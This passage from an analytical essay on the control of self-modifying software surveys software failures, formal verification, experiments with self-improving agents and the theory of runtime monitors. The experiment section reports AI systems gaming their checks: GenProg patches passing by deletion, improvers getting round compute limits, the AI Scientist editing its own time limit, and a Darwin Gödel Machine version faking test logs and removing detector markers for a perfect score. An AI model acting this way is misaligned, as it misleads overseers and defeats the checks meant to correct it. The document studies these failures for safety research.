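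The router had an old function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted the shares elsewhere in the program, and nobody retested Power Peg. In 2012 engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, reusing a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

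When the market opened, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had no working count, so it kept running and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. In trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so the flag now started Power Peg on all eight servers.

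Each server followed its own code. A proof that the new code was correct would have been valid, but it would not have covered a server that didn't have that code. The failure arose because the machines were not all running the program that the engineers had in mind. A self-modifying system that runs as many copies could fail in the same way whenever a new version changes the meaning of a message and one copy is still on the old version.

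Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but, in the SEC's view, never considered more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any of its systems.

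### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one bad instruction can crash the whole computer. To keep up with attackers, the company regularly sends new detection rules, which the software already on the customer's machine interprets. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world, affecting 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate.

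CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had introduced a new type of rule that February. The file that defined this type listed 21 inputs, but the code that supplied them provided only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of that type, including those in the tests, had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked at the missing value. One of the rules in the July update required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of the list and the system crashed.

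A program called the Content Validator had approved the update. It checked new rules against the definition file, which listed 21 inputs, so it accepted a rule that used the 21st even though that rule was not valid for the program customers were running.

Here too the software followed its instructions, since the rule called for a comparison with the 21st input and the software attempted one. The main fault was a mismatch between the specification and the code. The problem could have stayed small if CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a few machines, but the company had no staged rollout for individual rules. It has since added one, along with a check that the specification and the code have the same number of inputs, and tests that put a real value in every field. By 29 July about 99% of the affected software was back online.

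CrowdStrike stresses that these rules are configuration data, not code. The July crash is a reason not to treat changes to settings as less risky than changes to code, as companies often do. A self-modifying system that could edit only its settings could still crash itself this way.

| Failure | Main gap | What the program followed | A check that would probably have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
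| Ariane 5 | Intent and specification | Its code and its specification | Run the real unit on the new trajectory |
| Therac-25 at Tyler | Specification and code, so far as a specification existed | Its code, but not the operator's entry | Compare the turntable with the other settings |
| Knight Capital | Code and world | On each server, the code installed there | Have a second person compare the eight servers |
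| CrowdStrike | Specification and code | Its code, which didn't match the definition file | Test a rule with a real value in the 21st field |

These checks seem easy only because people now know where to look. Before the launch of Ariane 5, reviewers had dealt with thousands of potential problems, and the one they missed didn't stand out from the rest.

### How often each gap is to blame

Four famous accidents can't show which gap is the most common. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tried to find out more systematically in *Out of control* (2003), a guide to failures of industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents HSE analysed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

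| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

These figures are often quoted, but they come from a small sample. Even if the incidents had been selected at random, a share of 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of anything from about 29% to 61%. The incidents also involve whole control systems, including wiring and valves, and not only software. The analysis dates from 1995, though the HSE said in 2003 that its findings still applied.

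The row on changes after commissioning is the most relevant to self-modification. A fifth of the incidents came from a change to a system already in service. We can't calculate the risk of such a change from this, because nobody knows how many changes people made to similar systems in total. The risk would be one in a thousand if they made 7,000 changes and one in ten if they made 70.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, found a similar pattern in the errors that engineers discovered while testing the assembled systems of two NASA probes. She classed 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The most common sources were requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings about how the software would interact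 with the rest of the system. Coding mistakes were probably less common partly because engineers would already have removed many of them when they tested each module separately. The errors also show testing succeeding, since engineers found them before launch.

Leveson and Turner likewise thought the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors at all. Most computer-related accidents they knew of came from omissions in the requirements or from conditions in the surroundings that the software handled badly.

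Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that people who build complicated systems keep discovering requirements after the systems are in use. Their *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed after something went wrong in flight. Mostly the engineers had to add requirements to deal with rare events or make up for failing hardware; the old requirements were rarely incorrect. So people need to be able to change a program even if they got everything right at the start, and a system that preserved its original specification would make that harder.

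### Software with machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence that people can control ordinary software comes from the small amount of it that has a mathematical proof. Three studies by different groups show how much control such proofs provide.

The best-known proof is for seL4, an operating system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C do only what a precise specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or reads memory past the end of a list, as the CrowdStrike software did. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

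Writing the kernel took about two person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. The proof revealed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through testing and use.

The effort of updating a proof after later changes matters more for a self-modifying system. Klein and colleagues found that the proof was usually easy to update after small, local changes. But one new feature, which affected less than 5% of the code, invalidated many of the facts that the rest of the proof relied on, and redoing the proof took about a person-year. Even if each change took only a week of an expert's time, a system that made ten changes every working day would need 50 full-time experts. Language models that write proofs could greatly reduce this work.

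Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, allow a direct comparison between verified and ordinary software. Xuejun Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs, runs them through several compilers and looks for differences in the results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports that they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

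One of these compilers was CompCert, whose central parts have a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test CompCert with Csmith and found no errors in the parts the proof covered. They did find some in a part that had no proof. Another error arose because the formal description of the processor left out the size of a 16-bit field, so the compiler sometimes produced a number that didn't fit. This was very similar to the Ariane 5 error, but a later tool caught it.

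In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three larger systems, each with machine-checked proofs, that keep shared data consistent across several computers. They tested the systems, read their code, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could make a prover crash count as a successful check.

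A gate with that last fault would accept any change that crashed its prover. Nobody had tried to exploit the fault, but an optimizing process could find it by accident and would keep any change that got through.

Proof seems to nearly eliminate mismatches between specification and code, at least for programs of a few thousand lines. The remaining errors are in the specification and where the program interacts with everything outside it. In the HSE's sample, only about one incident in seven had its primary cause in design and implementation, so perfect proofs of that step might not have prevented most of the others. This is why the proposals for guaranteed safe AI also require a world model.

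### What this says about programs that change themselves

In these cases, skilled people with every reason to be careful missed dangerous errors in programs that stayed the same or changed only when people changed them. The overseers of a system that rewrites itself will miss more, because they will have more changes to check and less time for each, and none of them will have written the code.

Software that rewrites itself can fail in the same ways. Any system can inherit code whose assumptions no longer hold, run two versions that interpret a flag differently, or check its changes against a description that doesn't match the code. None of this requires intelligence or a goal. At Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, the trouble started with a change that somebody thought was routine, and both companies had lighter procedures for such changes. If a system makes ten changes a day, people will be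 under constant pressure to treat most of them as routine.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often changes to ordinary software go badly wrong, because people publish inquiries into disasters and not into the thousands of updates that worked. CrowdStrike, for example, had sent out several rules of the new type before the one that failed. An estimate would require the total number of changes, and none of the studies here has that number. The cases do show that good engineers can lose control of a program in ways they didn't foresee.

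The Space Shuttle's flight software changed many times and still had very few errors. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Charles Fishman, 1996) reports that the last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error each. To let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, the software group had to change 6,366 lines, and the specification for that change ran to 2,500 pages. Their success shows that people can keep control of a program that keeps changing. But the group had about 260 people, worked slowly, and finished the specification before anyone wrote the code. A program that proposed its own changes and installed them the same day would lose most of what made the Shuttle software reliable.

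Perhaps machines could supply that care instead. A system that improves itself might also write better tests, and it would check the 2,000th page as carefully as the first. At Knight, an automated reviewer that read every change could easily have detected that one of the eight servers was different. This kind of review could make self-modifying software safer than software that people maintain by hand. It would work best on faults that are visible in the code or settings. It would have helped less with Ariane 5, because the missing information was in a document that the partners had agreed to leave out, and the reviewer would have had to request it.

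People also eventually found and repaired most of these faults, because the evidence had not changed. The Ariane investigators recovered the two units from a swamp, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation. Hager could reproduce the Tyler accident because the machine ran the same code in April as it had in March. If the software had rewritten itself 200 times in between, he might have failed to reproduce it however fast he typed, unless someone had kept the old version and a record of which version was running on the day of the accident. Repairs can also introduce new faults, but people have to find the original fault before they can attempt a repair.

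All of these failures were accidents, so they show that software can cause trouble without scheming. They are a limited guide to self-modifying systems, though. The Therac-25's software had no goal that passing its tests would serve, and no process had selected it for getting past AECL's engineers. A self-modifying system keeps the changes that pass its checks, so it tends to accumulate faults that those checks can't detect, including faults that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The history of ordinary software provides little evidence of how strong that tendency is.

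## What programs that rewrite themselves have done in experiments

Experiments with self-modifying programs give more direct evidence than ordinary software does about whether such programs accumulate faults that their checks can't detect. These experiments began more than forty years ago, and the first such fault appeared almost immediately.

### A rule that took credit

Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program made of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an idea has been useful, look at its extreme cases". EURISKO stored its rules in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a rule could edit other rules or itself. Each rule had a score called its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to something valuable.

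In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that one of the first rules the program created quickly reached almost the highest possible "worth", a proxy score for how valuable a rule was. He later found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. A rule could therefore raise its worth either by making discoveries or by changing the record of who had made them.

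Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the rules could edit any part of the program, including any safeguards he added. He eventually made a small part of the code impossible for the rules to edit. EURISKO also wrote a rule that all rules written by the program were bad and should be deleted. That rule applied to itself, and EURISKO happened to delete it early on, which solved the problem.

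EURISKO also did useful work. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller*, and EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat, who regularly went through its ideas and discarded bad ones, gave himself about 60% of the credit. For decades other researchers had little besides his account, so we don't know how many of EURISKO's other rules inflated their worth without his noticing.

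### Patches that passed the tests

Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues developed GenProg from 2009. It repairs other programs rather than itself, but it repeatedly proposes and tests changes, as many self-modifying systems do. It copies, deletes and moves lines in a faulty program, keeps the variants that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for about $8 each.

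Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues re-examined these repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Some of the test scripts had not properly checked the programs' output. With proper checks, GenProg's patches passed the tests for only 18 of the bugs and were correct for only 2. Most of the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems amounted to deleting part of the program. Some removed features that people wanted or opened security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

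Deletion works so well because it can remove a fault along with a feature that no test checks. Suppose the payments program crashes on some lists while printing a receipt. Deleting the receipt step stops the crash, and the new version passes every test unless one of them checks for a receipt.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes how GenProg had to repair a sorting program. The test checked whether any numbers in the output were out of order. The repaired program passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order.

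The figure of 55 bugs went unchallenged for three years, until another team checked the patches closely. GenProg made its edits more or less blindly, so a program can produce these results without understanding its tests.

### Language models that edit their own scaffolds

A language model can read a description of the goal and propose a sensible change. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used one to rewrite a short program called an improver. An improver receives some code and a way of scoring it, asks the language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can receive itself:

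Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. An improver's score, û, is the average score of the programs it produces for some test task. The improver can't edit the test task's score, but it chooses its own successor, so part of the gate is in the code that the system rewrites.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data rose over the first few rounds. One improver from these runs also beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed for. On one kind of logic puzzle, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the score that the rewriting was meant to raise fell on average, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%.

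The score had a flaw. Zelikman and colleagues calculated accuracy by counting the predictions that matched the answers and dividing by the number of test items. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which produced an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. For example, if there are 30 items and the software compares every prediction with every answer instead of only its own, it makes 900 comparisons. If half match, the calculation gives 450/30, or 1,500%. An accuracy above 100% is obviously wrong, but a similar flaw that raised it from 70% to 80% would have looked like progress.

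When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on computing, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop favoured them. Fewer than 1% of 10,000 proposed improvers got round a safety restriction, and adding a warning did not measurably reduce the rate. The rate for GPT-4 was 0.42%. At that rate, a system that proposed ten improvers a day would produce about 15 a year that got round the restriction.

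The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and university researchers presented in 2024, is a system for automating machine-learning research. It starts with a small working experiment, proposes ideas, edits the experiment's code, runs it and writes a paper, which a language model then reviews. It can't edit its underlying models or the reviewer. When experiments ran too long, it sometimes tried to change its own time limit instead of making the code faster. In another case, an ordinary programming mistake made it save its progress so often that it used nearly a terabyte of storage, which could have done damage on a shared computer. The developers had done little to isolate the system and recommended stronger isolation.

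### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* is a coding agent that edits its own Python code, including its tools and the way it organises its work. It can't change the language model, the benchmark that scores it, or the procedure that picks which version to modify next. Each new version first attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive and attempts more tasks. The most promising versions attempt 200.

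The system produced 80 new versions in about two weeks. The best one solved 50.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first version. The margin of error with 200 tasks is about seven percentage points either way, so luck can't explain most of the gain.

Choosing the best of many versions exaggerates the improvement. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so about a third of the apparent gain didn't carry over.

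Most of the changes were ones a human engineer might have added. For example, the agent learned to replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose between them. The changes also worked with other language models. When the researchers switched the agent's model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version of the agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best version solved 59.5%.

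The archive accepts versions that score lower than their parents, as long as they can still edit code. The score twice fell and then rose again on the way to the best version. A gate that accepted only improvements would have blocked those two steps, although the search might have found another route.

### The markers test

The agent's language model sometimes wrote that it had used tools when it had not. When working with a very long text, it would write out a command and a made-up result without running anything. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes a log that falsely showed the agent running its tests and passing them all. This log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

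The researchers asked the system to modify itself to stop making these false reports. To detect them, they had the scaffold put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text the model wrote, the model was imitating a tool call. For each of three tasks, a version could earn up to 1 point for having no detected false reports, and then up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, with a maximum of 2.

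The test ran for 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67 and solved part of the problem. Version 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them, and had left the underlying problem unsolved.

Suppose a version makes *f* false reports and the detector can recognise a share *d* of them. The first part of the score depends on the number detected, *f* × *d*. A version can therefore get full marks on this part either by making no false reports (*f* = 0) or by removing the markers the detector needs to recognise them (*d* = 0).

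The false solution was easier to find, just as deleting a failing test is easier than fixing the code. The system reached it after two modifications, while the real solution was still incomplete in version 96. The system also tends to choose high-scoring versions as parents, so a version with a false solution can have more descendants than one with a real but partial solution.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent it, because the detector relied on a log that the agent produced. A proxy score is unreliable if the system can edit the evidence behind it, even if it can't edit the formula.

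The archive recorded every change, so people could see what version 114 had done. The edit looked like a routine reorganisation of the log. A perfect score after two modifications is a reason to look closer, but people might not have noticed an edit that raised the score from 1.2 to 1.4 in the same way.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to analyze its failures and write instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. The language models and the evaluation stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the method for choosing which version to modify was also fixed.

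One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The best agents' typical accuracy rose from 0% to 71.0%, while an agent designed by people scored 63.0%. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of this gain came from learning the format.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and a robotics task, and prevented them from changing further. They ran each procedure for 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to maths olympiad problems. The resulting agents reached 63.0%, while those produced by the original procedure typically stayed at 0%. The gain was almost as large when the researchers transferred only the evolved procedure, without the agent that had evolved with it.

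This is good evidence that a program can improve the way it improves, but it doesn't show that such gains compound. The researchers also let everything evolve for 200 rounds on the grading task. Runs that started from the evolved agents reached 64.0%, and runs that started from scratch reached 61.0%. With only five runs of each, that difference could easily be chance, so the evolved procedure may mostly save time.

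The procedures had come to include some sensible practices, such as recording how each version performed and keeping notes for later rounds. One agent noted that its latest version had become much too lenient, accepting 94% of the papers, and planned a stricter approach.

The paper's safety discussion describes isolated environments, limits on time and memory, and published logs of every change. The agents had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents direct leaks but "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". They warn that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that the safeguards may become harder or even impossible to maintain as the systems grow more capable. They think society will have to decide how much to trust them, and don't expect absolute guarantees. Their main experiments measured how well the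 agents did their tasks, not whether the agents kept respecting limits.

### Better scores without a safety audit

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to base each edit on more information. Earlier systems of this kind usually based a change on a single failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If one agent succeeded where another failed, the second can adapt what worked. Agents can edit their scaffold, the code around the language model, but not the model itself. Coding tests measure the results.

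The agent's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks and from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench gain is only six tasks, so luck could explain much of it.

The researchers ran the older Huxley-Gödel Machine on the same budget, and its Polyglot score rose 27 percentage points to 77.9%. They then tested its evolved agent on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It solved 13.3% of them, slightly fewer than the 16.7% its ancestor had solved. The drop may be chance, but the gain on Polyglot brought no visible benefit on SWE-bench Pro. The Mendel agent solved 26.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

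Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent repetitions and did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents. They also warn that a bad edit can persist in later descendants. The coding tests can't show whether the agent that scored 93.2% is as safe as its ancestor or much less safe.

### Agents that become less safe as they improve

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety as well as the performance of agents that changed themselves by training their own models, storing memories, creating tools, or reorganising their workflow. Nobody was trying to make the agents less safe, but the methods selected for task performance and had no check on safety.

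One coding agent worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it a separate set of requests for harmful code.

| Agent | What it changed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with a memory | Its notes on past tasks | From 99.4% to 54.4% | From 0.6% to 20.6% |
| Agent with an evolving workflow | The order and number of its model calls | From 36.3% to 5.6% | From 54.4% to 83.1% |

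The first agent's language model did not change. But Shao and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no notes, so part of the drop may come from having extra text about coding in front of each request. Giving another agent equally long notes on something unrelated would help separate the two effects.

The second agent settled on a seemingly harmless workflow of writing three answers and choosing the best. But the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request may also be the most harmful. This agent was also far from safe at the start.

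Training on self-generated data made every tested model less safe. Safety declined gradually over runs of 200 training steps, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In agents that kept a memory of past interactions, the decline could be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, so a check at round 50 would have missed the problem.

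Two other results show less about change over time. In 25 cases designed to test whether agents would create and reuse insecure tools, the eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The agents weren't compared with an earlier version, so this result doesn't show that they had deteriorated. In another 40 cases, the researchers wrote the agents' memories themselves. In more than 60% of these cases, several leading models followed strategies that had earned good ratings but harmed the customer or the business. They never did so without the memories. This shows that misleading memories can lead agents to act harmfully, but not how often agents acquire such memories.

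The remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. After one model trained itself, extra safety training raised its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### How much these experiments can tell

The experiments show that programs that rewrite themselves do tend to keep faults that the checks miss. This happened with rules that a program wrote for itself, with blind edits and with changes made by language models, and under several kinds of score. The experiments don't show how common this is, partly because of how people found the failures.

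| System | What it couldn't edit | How people found the failure |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | At first, nothing | Lenat examined a rule with a surprisingly high worth |
| GenProg | The tests | Another team re-examined its patches |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The language model and the task scores | The accuracy was impossible |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The language model and the detector | The researchers reviewed the recorded changes |
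| Coding agent with a memory | The language model | The researchers ran a separate safety test |

Researchers can report only the failures they notice, and several of these were easy to notice. Any they missed would be counted as successes, so failures may be more common than the papers suggest. But the published cases could also make such failures seem more common than they are, as inquiries into software disasters can. None of these papers gives a rate of serious failures per accepted change.

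The number of runs is also small. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. If a serious failure occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs would show it (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

All the language-model systems ran in restricted settings, with limited tasks and usually some isolation from other computers. This limited both the harm they could do and the kinds of failure they could show. Most left the underlying model fixed. A system that also retrained its model could change in ways that are harder to inspect, and Shao and colleagues' results on self-training are not encouraging. The models in the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine are much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models may follow instructions such as "don't change the markers" more reliably, but they may also be better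 at hiding violations.

Some newer systems also leave less time for checks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task. Testing each finished version before it starts work would not cover these changes.

It is also hard to show that a failure builds up over many changes. Gong and colleagues point out that an isolated failure doesn't establish drift, and that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that one version passed them to the next, since all the descendants might, for instance, use the same flawed language model. The gradual decline during self-training comes closest to the example constructed by Moser and colleagues, in which the measured score rises while the true one falls. But that decline occurred over 200 training steps, and a system could go through many more in years of use.

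### An experiment that would tell more

A better experiment would start many copies of the same agent and let each one change itself several hundred times. In one group, a coding score would decide which changes to keep, as in most current systems. In a second group, the agents would propose changes in the same way, but the experimenters would choose at random among the changes that left the agent able to run. If safety fell only in the first group, selection by coding score would be the likely cause. If it fell equally in both, the changes themselves would be enough to explain it. In a third group, changes could also have to pass a safety test before being kept, which would show whether passing that test keeps the agents safe on tests they have never faced.

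A separate team would hold those other tests, which would check how the agent responds to harmful requests, whether it reports its own work truthfully, and whether it still stops when told to. The team would run the tests on a copy of each accepted version, so the results could not affect the agents or the choice of changes. Some groups should also retrain their language models.

To estimate how many failures people miss, the team could plant weaknesses in the gate without telling the reviewers. Suppose the agents exploit 20 of the planted weaknesses and the reviewers notice 15 of these exploits, or 75%. If the reviewers also notice 6 exploits of weaknesses that nobody planted, the true number of such exploits is probably about 6/0.75, or 8.

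Thirty runs in each group would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible, since the Mendel Gödel Machine's runs took roughly two to four days on eight processors. If the planted weaknesses led to more obvious exploits than the natural ones, the estimate of missed failures would be too low. Some of the planted weaknesses should therefore be exploitable through edits that look like routine tidying, as the removal of the markers did.

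## What monitoring can guarantee

In most of the experiments with self-modifying programs, people discovered a failure only after the faulty version had run. A monitor is a mechanism or person that watches a running system and can raise an alarm or intervene. It can catch some of the problems that a gate misses, but only if they have visible effects while there is still time to act.

### Rules that a watching program can enforce

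*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes which rules one program can enforce on another just by watching its steps and halting it before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

A monitor like this has access only to the run in progress, so it can enforce only rules that each run obeys or breaks by itself. Because the monitor has no information about future steps, it must halt the program at the first violation, even if later steps would have corrected it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that only safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, meet all these conditions.

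A monitor can, for example, enforce the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the first read, then halts the program at its next attempt to send a message.

A monitor can't enforce the rule that a customer who pays always gets the service. However long the customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so the monitor can never establish that the seller's program has broken the rule. Halting the program would only ensure that the service never came. The monitor can block every other action until the program delivers, but the program might then do nothing. It is often better to change the rule. If the customer's money stays in a holding account until delivery, the rule becomes "no money moves before delivery", which is a safety property.

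Adding a deadline doesn't let a monitor guarantee delivery. "Deliver within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time. A monitor can enforce "deliver within 60 steps of the program" by halting the program before the 61st step if it hasn't delivered by then, but the customer still gets nothing.

Monitoring fails to enforce rules about secrets for another reason. Suppose the payments program must not reveal anything about a customer's balance. Whether a message reveals the balance depends on what the program would have sent if the balance had been different, and a monitor that watches one run has no record of the other. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the program reads a balance, but this also blocks harmless messages.

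This kind of monitor checks a program's steps rather than its code, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which version is running. If the payments program rewrites itself 200 times, a monitor on its network connection can enforce the same rule on the last version as on the first, even if nobody understands how the last version works.

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that every relevant step reaches the monitor, and that the program can't write to the monitor's memory. Self-modification can accidentally break the second assumption. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that the rule covers only those someone has identified. If the monitor watches for calls to one function, it will miss messages that a new version sends through a different function. A monitor at the point where data leaves the machine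 is harder to bypass than one that relies on the program's own log, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector did.

### What rewriting the program adds

Another option is to edit the program before it runs. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider studied automatic rewriters whose edited programs must always obey the rule. If the original program already obeyed it, the edited version must behave equivalently.

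One example is a policy that protects a secret file. Untrusted programs may list the contents of the folder that holds the file, but must behave as they would if it weren't there. No monitor can enforce this policy, because it would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that any listing leaves out the secret file. This change prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect the behaviour of those that would have ignored it.

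The rewriter doesn't need to work out whether the original program would have broken the rule, which may be undecidable. Designers of self-modifying systems can often avoid the same kind of question. For example, they can remove a password from the machine instead of predicting whether a new version would misuse it.

Rewriting has limits too. Hamlen and colleagues consider the rule that a program must stop on at least one input, and they count two programs as equivalent if both stop on the same inputs. If a rewriter could enforce this rule, someone could decide whether any given program obeys it.

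1. Write a program M′ that takes a number *i* and an input *s*, and runs M on *s* for *i* steps. M′ stops if M stops in that time, and otherwise runs forever.
2. Give M′ to the rewriter. The edited program has to obey the rule, so it stops on some input. Search until you find one, say the number *j* with the input *s*.
3. Run M on *s* for *j* steps. If M stops, it obeys the rule.
4. If M doesn't stop, M′ runs forever on an input where the edited program stops. The rewriter has therefore changed the program's behaviour, which it may do only if M′ broke the rule. So M′ never stops, and neither does M.

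This procedure would always give the right answer to an undecidable question, so no such rewriter exists.

Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's earlier result. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but it can't enforce every safety property. A monitor whose only response is to halt the program can't enforce the rule that the program must never halt. A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose a program declares that it has finished with a shared resource, and the system gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor can report the violation, but both programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the declaration, whether the first program would ever use the resource again.

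A self-modifying program can change the protection that a rewriter adds to its code. If it removes apparently useless instructions to run faster, it might also remove the filter that hides the secret file. The rewriter therefore has to process every new version before that version runs, and the program must not be able to edit the rewriter. It's often simpler to put the filter in the operating system, which produces the listing.

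### A simple controller in reserve

Halting is a poor response if the system is flying an aircraft. In the 1990s Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex design to let people replace control software in a running plant without having to trust the replacement. A complex controller runs the plant while a monitor checks the plant's state. If the plant nears the limit of the states from which a simple, well-tested controller can keep it safe, the monitor switches to that controller. Sha has cited the Boeing 777, which normally uses a sophisticated flight controller and has a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

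Suppose a self-modifying program drives a car towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. From a speed *v*, it needs a distance of

*v*²/(2 × 5)

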